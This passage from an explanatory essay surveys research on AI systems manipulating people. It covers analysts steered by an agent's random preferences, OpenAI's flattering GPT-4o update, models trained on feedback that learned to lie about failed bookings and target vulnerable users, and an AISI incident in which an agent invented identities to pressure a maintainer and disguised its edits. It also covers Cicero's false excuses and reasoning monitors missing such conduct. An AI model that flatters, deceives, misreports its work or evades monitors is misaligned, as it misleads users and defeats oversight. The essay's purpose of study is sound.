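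The analysts chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points. If the agent had no influence, they would be expected to choose its option 50% of the time. The table gives the four effects the researchers had registered. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the agent's preference had no effect.

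| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option in the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a side the analyst had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with the analyst's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

The results for the recommendation itself could be due to chance. In an unplanned analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the coin flips alone predicted 82% of recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, a difference of about ten correct guesses among 50 people. A model fitted to so few people can pick up noise. If the result holds up, the agent could change a conclusion by influencing the steps that lead to it, without having to win an argument about the conclusion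 itself.

Little of this showed in the analysts' own accounts. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated points the agent had made, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected that the agent's preferences had been set at random.

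### Persuasion or sensible delegation

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. KIberblick reports that for 39% of the decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An analyst who thinks either method is fine loses nothing by accepting the one the agent suggests, and the agent was doing much of the work anyway. The agent might have had nearly as much influence by writing the code for one option without arguing for it.

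Going along with the AI was also a reasonable policy. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. People who override a good assistant to prove their independence will often make their work worse.

When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, so indifference is probably not the only reason experts defer. Still, these analysts may not have held their views firmly, since they knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject. Wright suggests that a farmer might have resisted more.

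Experience may not protect people much. 凤凰网 reports that neither research experience, education nor trust in AI reliably changed how far the analysts followed the agent, although a study of 50 people could easily miss such differences. In *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, Requarth (2026) describes a senior neuroscientist who wasn't worried about taking AI feedback on her grant proposals because her "mind is active". He cites research in which warning people that an AI was biased did not help them avoid its influence.

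The experiment somewhat supports the idea that an AI can influence the people who consult it much more than it can influence the public. It doesn't show that an AI could talk an expert into something harmful, because both options were always defensible, the data were invented, and no real farm depended on the result. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started.

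### Whether advisers gain this kind of power

Even a trusted adviser may not control the person being advised. The participants were analysts who reported to the cooperative's board, although Wright describes them as playing the board itself. A real board could question the analysis, hire a second analyst or reject the recommendation because members disliked it. Powerful people usually have several advisers who compete for influence, and they know that each adviser wants something. They also tend to have strong views on the subjects that matter most to them, which a coin flip would not have changed.

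These checks depend on the advisers being independent. If two analysts use the same model, the second opinion may repeat the slant of the first. KIberblick reports that when the researchers gave the agent no preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts in different offices who relied on it could therefore reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation. This could happen without anyone planning it, and it resembles Altman's worry about a whole world talking to one model.

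A misaligned AI would also have to identify the decisions that matter to its aims and push the same way in many separate conversations. Obviously bad recommendations would invite scrutiny, so it would do better to look for cases where several defensible choices together produce the result it wants. Such cases are common in data analysis and in safety testing of AI systems, where Herdağdelen and colleagues fear that deference could let a model's own leanings decide the outcome of the research meant to keep it in check. A reviewer looking only for mistakes would find none, but repeating the analysis with the other defensible choices could show whether the conclusion depended on them.

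## Two cases of manipulation without instructions

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers gave the model something to argue for, even if they chose it by flipping a coin. That measures how well a model can persuade, but not whether it would manipulate anyone unasked. A model might do so because its training rewarded it for pleasing people, or because deceiving someone would help it finish a task. The best-known example of manipulation to please is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users. Manipulation to finish a task occurred during a security test in July 2026, when an AI agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer.

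### The flattering update

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday night to limit the damage, and began to restore an earlier version on Monday.

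Nobody had told the model to flatter people. OpenAI explains that during post-training it scores a model's answers with several reward signals, which measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. How the model ends up behaving depends on how much each signal counts.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT about a plan to leave a steady job to sell candles. A careful answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a gushing one scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the careful answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. If it counts for half, the gushing answer wins by 7 to 6.5. OpenAI believes that its changes together had a similar effect, weakening the influence of the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

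OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the new signal. The case therefore fits the idea that rewarding approval teaches flattery, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

OpenAI's checks before release had missed the problem. It had no test for flattery, and the model did well on the other tests. Users in a small trial liked the new version, but their approval couldn't show whether the model had learned to win it by flattering them. Some expert testers did say that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

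In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users come to regret. It would do less about praise that users never learn was undeserved, since they may stay satisfied for years.

Flattery that wins approval by bypassing a person's judgement is manipulation in the sense used here. But OpenAI published no measurements of what users came to believe or do, so the case is better evidence that training can teach a model to seek approval than that the model changed many people's minds.

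### Learning whom to manipulate

Two experiments from 2024 tested the mechanism more directly, on models much smaller than today's. In the first, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, played by other language models. They used four settings:

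- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked the model to support them. It learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The model's booking tool failed, which users couldn't see and didn't like to hear about. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did, they enjoyed it and rated the model's later messages more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
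- **Politics.** Users liked agreement, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

The model behaved well in most of these settings at first, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training.

Not every therapy user would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also tried making only 2% of them do so. The model learned to encourage those users and kept giving the others sensible advice. This behavior gets the most thumbs up. If 20 out of 1,000 users reward encouragement and 980 reward good advice, a model would get 20 thumbs up by encouraging everyone, 980 by giving everyone good advice, and 1,000 by giving each group what it rewards. The background information given to the model described the 2% as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target such users when that description was left out.

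Targeting also makes the behaviour harder to find. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal the behaviour.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety training data, which made up as much as 75% of the data in some runs, and the harmful behaviour hardly declined. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

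The researchers gave the simulated users exploitable weaknesses, so the experiment shows what training on feedback can do when such users exist, not how common they are. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic.

### Making wrong answers convincing

The second experiment used real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using an automatic score that imitates human ratings. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. People judged the models' work from before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

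The reading model was trained in two versions, one using a score based on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other using a score designed for the task. In all three cases, people approved more of the model's work after training, although the work was hardly more often correct.

| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong work accepted before | Wrong work accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
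| Reading, general score | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific score | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on quick tests, which wrong programs often passed.

Wen and colleagues said this arose from standard training, without anyone trying to make a model misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The scoring model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. When they reran the original training, the model chose the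 same answer letter about 98% of the time and apparently learned to defend it whatever the question.

They then retrained a newer model with the general score and full passages, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the score rose, whereas accuracy had fallen in their rerun of the original.

Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said that shortened inputs are common outside the richest laboratories, and that withholding the passage imitates the situation of real raters, who don't have time to check long documents.

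The critique is persuasive about the reading task, because a developer who wanted correct answers would let the model read the passage. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human judgements, and for programming, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problems, they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. Readers also accepted more wrong answers, whatever caused the model to give them. So the experiment still suggests that a model learns to sound right when its training can't reward being right. Jones and Bergen saw the same danger in ratings of answers that nobody can verify. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training creates that situation.

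Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users rather than paid raters. Carroll worked on both the critique and the experiment with simulated users, so at least one of the critics takes the idea seriously.

### Opinion change in ordinary conversations

A model can influence someone without flattering them or lying. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and users who asked for information or advice, based on questions from Reddit. They told the models to be persuasive in one version and gave them only minimal instructions in the other. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

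The study found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 model replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. The models' rate is less alarming than it sounds because the most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of their replies and 22.6% of the human comments. People relied more than models did on negative emotions and personal testimony, and only people used threats. The study didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and no real users took part.

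*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) did measure opinions. 616 British adults rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. Some talked to a version with no assigned position, and others to versions that were told to hold one side if they could defend it but were not told to persuade. A comparison group only recorded their own views.

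On a scale from 0 to 100, the version without a position moved people 3.7 points towards "not far enough", with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 6. The version instructed to say that feminism hadn't gone far enough moved them 9.6 points the same way, and the version with the opposite instruction moved them 3.8 points the other way. GPT-4o's own leaning therefore moved people about as far as an instruction to argue against that leaning did.

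This is some of the best evidence that a model can change opinions without anyone asking it to, but it covers only one model and one subject. Participants might also have felt awkward about saying that feminism had gone too far. And the model may have influenced them only by offering relevant facts, which it did in 73% of these conversations. In that case its influence was closer to the accidental kind that worried Altman than to manipulation.

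The study also provides evidence on flattery. An automated judge found that GPT-4o avoided challenging people in 98% of the conversations where it had no position. People enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive when GPT-4o avoided challenging them, but their opinions did not change more. This comparison is weak because GPT-4o challenged people in so few conversations. The interval for the difference in opinion change runs from about 0.5 points in one direction to 0.4 in the other, so the effect could be as large as the 0.37 points that GPT-4o produced without instructions.

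### The July 2026 incident

AISI measures models' hacking ability by asking them to break into simulated networks. In July 2026 it ran one such challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs went beyond the test and acted on the internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

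In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. Such a change needs a maintainer's approval, so the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. The agent also contacted other people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

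Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult goal and calls the incident the clearest real-world sign of such behaviour it has seen.

The ten runs were not independent decisions to misbehave, because one agent left public notes explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found the notes and used the accounts. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained effort. The same caution applies to the rate in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%.

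The test conditions also made trouble more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended limits to succeed. The mistake doesn't explain every case, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Human security testers often trick people as part of an exercise, so an agent in a hacking test has more reason to consider deception than one booking a holiday.

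### Whether the agent thought the maintainer was real

Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas" and often wrote in its reasoning that they were part of the exercise. If it believed this, it was not trying to deceive a real person, but its false identities were just as deceptive to the maintainer.

AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They then let copies of Mythos 5 continue in a simulation, and asked other copies whether the attack would be acceptable.

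After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But the copies that continued the task still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", they attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 also defended its belief badly. For instance, it often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. The researchers point out that a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. They call the model's inference "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it carry on.

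A weakness of the follow-up is that its people really were simulated, so a model that sensed this could attack them without accepting any risk of harm. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this part because it recognised simulations too often. Their evidence against Mythos 5 is stronger because its actions contradicted what it said when asked, but it might have accepted the question's premise when answering while still suspecting a simulation during the task. In many runs its reasoning didn't consider possible harm, which looks more like carelessness than a settled belief about whether the people were real.

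Six of the seven models in this part of the follow-up often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. In a separate set of simulations, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra also created false identities to deceive developers, and that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

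### Rewarded manipulation and manipulation as a means

GPT-4o's training rewarded approval from its users. This kind of manipulation can improve with every round of feedback and reach everyone who uses the product, but it mostly consists of telling people what they want to hear. Mythos 5 needed only one approval from the maintainer, whatever the maintainer thought of it. An agent can manipulate people this way even if it was never rewarded for influencing them, as long as it is trying to finish the task, has learned how people deceive each other and doesn't refrain from deceiving them.

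Outsiders can't tell whether rewards in training also contributed to the second case. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they say testing this would require details of how the company trained the model. A developer that rewards agents for completing hard tasks, regardless of how they do it, could also teach them to manipulate people, even if it never rewards them for users' approval.

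The two cases call for different kinds of prevention. OpenAI could reduce flattery by changing what it rewarded, but that would do little to stop an agent that treats a person as an obstacle, and neither would training a model to refuse harmful requests. Clear limits on the task would help, judging by the fall from every run to three in 25, but only where someone has foreseen the danger. AISI has since decided to control internet access more tightly and monitor tests as they run, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent's restraint.

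Reading a model's reasoning is a less reliable safeguard in both cases. Williams and colleagues found that their model justified encouraging harmful behaviour by appealing to the user's well-being, and Mythos 5's reasoning described its targets as simulated. A monitor that looks for stated bad intentions could miss both. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason.

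Much like a gatekeeper in the AI-box games, the maintainer could give an agent something it couldn't get alone. Mythos 5 turned to manipulation where its technical skill wasn't enough. It could already write the malicious code, so the incident doesn't show that AI learns to persuade before it learns to hack. The attempt failed against a maintainer who followed normal good practice and checked the code. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, so a busier maintainer might have agreed.

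## Systems that influence people without language

Every AI system in the cases so far influenced people with words. An AI that never learned language supposedly can't manipulate people this way, but the claim is hard to test because few such systems compete with people for anything. The board game Diplomacy allows a rare comparison, because AI has played it against people both with and without messages.

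In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Every turn they negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Promises aren't binding. One player's units can support another's, so players benefit from having allies and from noticing when an ally is about to attack. In a variant called Gunboat Diplomacy, players can't talk and have to guess each other's intentions from the moves.

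### How Cicero combined planning with language

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which plays the version with messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a system that plans its moves first and then writes messages to fit them:

1. A planner predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It picks Cicero's own moves, and the moves by the other player that would help Cicero most, among those the other player might plausibly make.
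3. A language model writes several possible messages that fit this plan.
4. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

The planner runs again whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. Its language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters. Meta further trained a model pretrained on internet text, using people's messages from about 40,000 online games. The part that evaluates each position was trained without any dialogue.

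The planner assumes that people balance their own advantage against habit. In simplified form, the chance of a move is proportional to

(how often people make it) × e^(value ÷ λ),

where a larger λ gives more weight to habit. Suppose that people in England's position attack 20% of the time and withdraw 80%, that attacking is worth 1 point more to England, and that λ is 0.5. Then e² ≈ 7.4 multiplies the weight of attacking, and the predicted chance of an attack is 1.48 ÷ (1.48 + 0.80), or 65%. Now England promises to withdraw, and people who write such messages attack only 5% of the time. The prediction falls to 28%. If attacking were worth 3 points more, it would stay above 95% despite the promise. Cicero can therefore respond to what people write without first judging whether they are sincere.

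Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its 82 opponents weren't told that they were playing an AI, and none of them showed any suspicion of it in their messages during the games. Cicero scored 25.8% on average, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal split among seven players would give each 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

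### Whether the words won the games

Those scores don't separate what Cicero gained by talking from what it gained by moving its pieces well. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, with three of the seven able to send messages. Copies that discussed their moves ended with only 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games (95% confidence interval, −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

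Copies of Cicero may be harder to persuade than people are, so the researchers also ran 24 games with two to four human players each. Cicero filled the other seats and won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games by chance. But it also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers.

To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned moves before negotiating, and logged Cicero's plans. An attempt counted as successful if a player's final moves included a suggested move that was not in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts on other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%.

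These players knew that some of their opponents were AI, and by the end they could usually tell which. They may have ignored Cicero's suggestions out of distrust, in which case the lower rate is weaker evidence of how well it argued. Even so, the results suggest that Cicero won mainly through strategy. Language could still be useful to a stronger persuader. Cicero's language model was far weaker than the models that later beat champion debaters, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the game with messages.

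### Whether Cicero deceived anyone

Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talks to. Meta presented honesty as one of Cicero's tactics, and Rock Paper Shotgun added in the headline of *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* that it never "intentionally" lies. These descriptions are based on Cicero writing its messages to match the moves it plans at that moment.

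Cicero can change its plan after sending a message, though, without telling anyone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. He says that when Cicero planned to attack a player, the filters rejected every honest message as harmful to its position, so it sent nothing. If it still needed the player afterwards, it often opened the next round by apologising for not having seen their message in time. Players often forgave it and kept cooperating.

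The excuse was false, since Cicero had received the message and planned around it. Zijlstra thinks the excuse came from the training data, in which people often give it after a silence. Cicero's honesty check compared messages with planned moves, so it didn't cover excuses about the past.

Whether Cicero was deceptive here depends mostly on how one defines deception. It created a false belief and gained from it, which is deception if one judges by effects, as Jones and Bergen do. Someone who requires an intention to mislead can still defend the headline, because the planner only chose moves and the language model only imitated what people write.

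Wongkamjan and colleagues found that people thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But an automated check found that Cicero broke a stated commitment to a person in 0.76% of messages, compared with 1.5% for messages between people. The check is rough, since about half of the cases it flagged were mistakes.

People's suspicions are even less reliable. People flagged 162 messages from others as lies and were right about five. The senders had admitted to 45 lies, so flagging 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

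### Building trust without a word

Meta also built Diplodocus, which plays Gunboat Diplomacy. Zijlstra recalls playing Austria in a game where Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into an Austrian home territory, normally an act of war. It then built fleets, which Zijlstra took as a sign of friendship, and repeatedly supported Austrian units for no tactical reason. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left Austria slightly exposed, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

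That account relies on one player's memory of one game. Diplodocus may have cooperated while cooperation was useful and attacked when it had an opening, without having planned the betrayal. But its moves still gave Zijlstra a false sense of safety without any words.

Diplodocus had learned from human games as well as from playing against itself. Bakhtin and colleagues report that an earlier system that learned only from playing itself was superhuman in two-player versions but did badly in games with several people, where its play didn't fit what human allies expect. An AI apparently needs to know how people behave to influence them in this game, and it can learn that without language.

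### Steering choices with rewards and timing

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested this more directly in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a small neural network on records of people playing simple games to predict the players' next choices. They then trained a second system to steer the first, rewarding it whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they used the second system on new people.

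| Task | What the system controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, over and over | Which square would pay on each turn | People chose the favoured square 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no preference |
| Press a key for a common shape but not for a rare one | When the rare shapes appeared | 11.7 errors per person, compared with 9.5 in random order |
| Invest money with a partner for ten rounds | How much the partner paid back | The system earned clearly more than a partner that repaid at random |

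In the squares task, the system had to give each square exactly 25 rewards, so it couldn't steer people toward one square by giving it more. Instead, it placed the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square. As a result, people saw the favoured square give rewards more often, although both had the same number.

In the investment game, the researchers tripled whatever a person invested, and the system decided how much to return. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. This resembles what Zijlstra described, except that here the researchers had rewarded the system for making as much money as possible. When they rewarded it for equal earnings instead, it narrowed the gap between its earnings and the investors'.

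The squares task and the investment game meet any reasonable definition of manipulation, because the system arranged what people experienced so that they would misjudge their situation. The shapes task is closer to causing someone to make a mistake. The practical effects were small, with 2.2 extra errors over 350 turns and rewards worth one cent each in the squares task.

The steering also depended on an accurate model of people. In simulations of human players, the system trained on human data got its favoured square chosen 76% of the time, compared with 58% for a system trained against a standard learning algorithm. *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which introduced the squares task, had reported a similar result for simulated players. They chose the favoured square 64% of the time when rewards were arranged with the right model, 55% with a simple schedule designed by hand,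 and 53% with the wrong model. In a later competition between academic teams, described in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025), a mathematical model of choice shaped behaviour better than psychological rules of thumb.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed the squares and shapes tasks and classed 36% of people as resistant to steering. People's behaviour before the steering began partly predicted who would be susceptible. The researchers propose using the same method to audit companies, by checking whether users' choices drift outside the normal range. A company could also use it to find the people who are easiest to steer.

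### Recommendation systems

Recommendation systems control what people see on a far larger scale. If a developer rewards such a system for keeping users over a long period, it can get more reward by changing what those users like.

For instance, suppose someone watches nature films for 30 minutes a day. If the system keeps recommending them, it gets 900 minutes of viewing in a 30-day month. If it mixes in celebrity gossip instead, the person finds the gossip dull and watches only 20 minutes a day for the first ten days, but then acquires a taste for it and watches 50 minutes a day for the remaining 20 days, which makes 200 + 1,000 = 1,200 minutes. A system rewarded for each day's viewing would stay with the films, while one rewarded for the month's total would switch to gossip, changing the person's taste without anyone having told it to.

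*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) uses similar reasoning to conclude that strategies that exploit changing preferences are "bound to arise" as developers optimise for long-term use. It favours the remedy in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which is to estimate how a system will influence users before it is released and train it to avoid unwanted influence.

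Much of the evidence that recommendation systems polarise people comes from simulations, which show feedback between users and algorithms pushing opinions apart. Such a result depends on how the programmer assumes that people respond. Experiments on real people are more mixed:

- In experiments published in 2023, researchers changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), showing people less from politically like-minded sources did not reduce polarised attitudes as predicted, and neither did showing them fewer reshared posts.
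- *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rankings that were personalised and rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised than neutral rankings did. It also cites work in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down people's feeds raised or lowered their dislike of the other side.
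- *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems with 9,386 social media users. Four of the five were designed to reduce polarisation, and the subtitle presents this as possible "without Sacrificing Engagement".

These experiments test whether a feed can change attitudes, but not whether any commercial system has learned to change its users because the changed users are worth more. There are good arguments that this could happen, but nobody has observed a company's system doing it in these studies.

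Recommendation systems are also an imperfect counterexample, because the posts they choose between are full of language, even if the systems understand none of it. They resemble the reward model that picked the best of 12 drafts for Llama, except that people write the drafts.

### Proposals to build AI that doesn't model people

If an AI needs a model of people to manipulate them, developers could try to build an AI that lacks such a model. Yudkowsky proposed this in *Behaviorist genie*, a page on the AI safety website Arbital. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. A behaviorist genie would not model minds in more detail than a short list of approved models allows, but it could still understand physical objects and technology well enough to be extremely useful.

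Yudkowsky calls the restriction "very severe" and says that most other problems of building a safe genie would remain. Developers would also need to detect reliably when the AI was modelling a person or something that people had partly shaped, which includes almost everything in a city. A commenter on the page doubted that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness, and thought that if an AI became dangerous as soon as it thought about people, something deeper had already gone wrong.

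In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that an AI's work can be harder to check if the AI has a model of its reviewers. Their example is an AI asked to design a city's transport system. Suppose half of its designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. If the AI has a model of the reviewers and learns to make bad designs look right, they might approve 60% of the bad ones too, and only 60% of the approved designs would be good. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it had trained on imitated human ratings.

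Kumar and Garrabrant also think that a minor bug could be enough to turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. But they list several difficulties with their own proposal. It is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want. Even a set of puzzles carries some information about the people who wrote it. An AI that models people may also perform better than one that doesn't. And reviewers who keep rejecting flawed designs can end up selecting the ones that fool them, even if the AI knows nothing about reviewers. They say their arguments are not meant to be decisive.

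The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has assessed a design called STEM AI, which would learn only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. Hubinger notes that it might still create other AI systems that model people. It also couldn't help with research on aligning AI, since that requires modelling people and AI systems. It might therefore speed up powerful technology, including more advanced AI, without making that AI safer.

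### What a delay would be worth

The counterexamples show that an AI without language can manipulate people, but each of these systems worked only where it controlled something people were already responding to, such as the pieces on a board or the rewards in a game. Dezfouli and colleagues had to train a new system for each game, using records of people playing it. A language model can discuss a city's traffic charge with one person and ask another for a donation without retraining. It can also approach strangers, as Mythos 5 did when it contacted a software maintainer who had no part in its test.

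However, a capable agent could learn language later or use a separate language model. Meta attached a small one to its planner to let it communicate with people, and anyone can now download much better ones. Keeping an agent away from language therefore means keeping it away from text, other AI systems and most of the internet. How long the agent stayed without language would depend more on the developer's security than on how hard language is to learn.

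The delay would be most useful if developers used it to study the agent's aims while it was still poor at fooling them. They would also have a clear warning sign if the agent tried to obtain text or reach a language model, since it would need neither for an engineering task. They would gain little by only waiting. If persuasion arrived along with superhuman general intelligence, as the older view expected, the protection would run out just as the AI became hardest to control.

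An AI system without language would be much harder to instruct. People can tell a language model what they want in ordinary words, including the exceptions and the reasons. Developers of such a system have to express all of that as a reward, and Dharna and colleagues collect many cases of agents that satisfied a reward as written but defeated its purpose.

Developers would also lose the ability to question the system. A language model's answers can mislead, but developers can compare them with what it does. AISI found that Mythos 5 kept attacking in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm a real person. Nobody could have found that contradiction in an agent that can't answer. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that if people oversee how an AI thinks, it will probably learn about people in order to satisfy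 them. A developer who rules out models of people may therefore have to give up that oversight too.

Cicero's design suggests a compromise, in which one part plans without words and another part talks, whereas in an ordinary language model the same network does both. Developers could then read the plan and compare it with the messages. But Bakhtin and colleagues found that their filter caught only 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, even in a game where a plan is a short list of moves.

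## Which danger came first in OpenAI's risk ratings

OpenAI's risk ratings are the closest thing to a dated record of which dangerous abilities AI gained first. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set out a scheme for rating models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for the other three.

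That looks like confirmation that persuasion comes early, but it depends on what "medium" meant.

### What the levels required

The table shortens OpenAI's definitions.

| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | As persuasive as a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a typical person | As persuasive as someone who can bring about change across a whole country |
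| CBRN | Helps experts create a known threat | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat, or an expert create a new one |
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed at key tasks | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended systems without human help |
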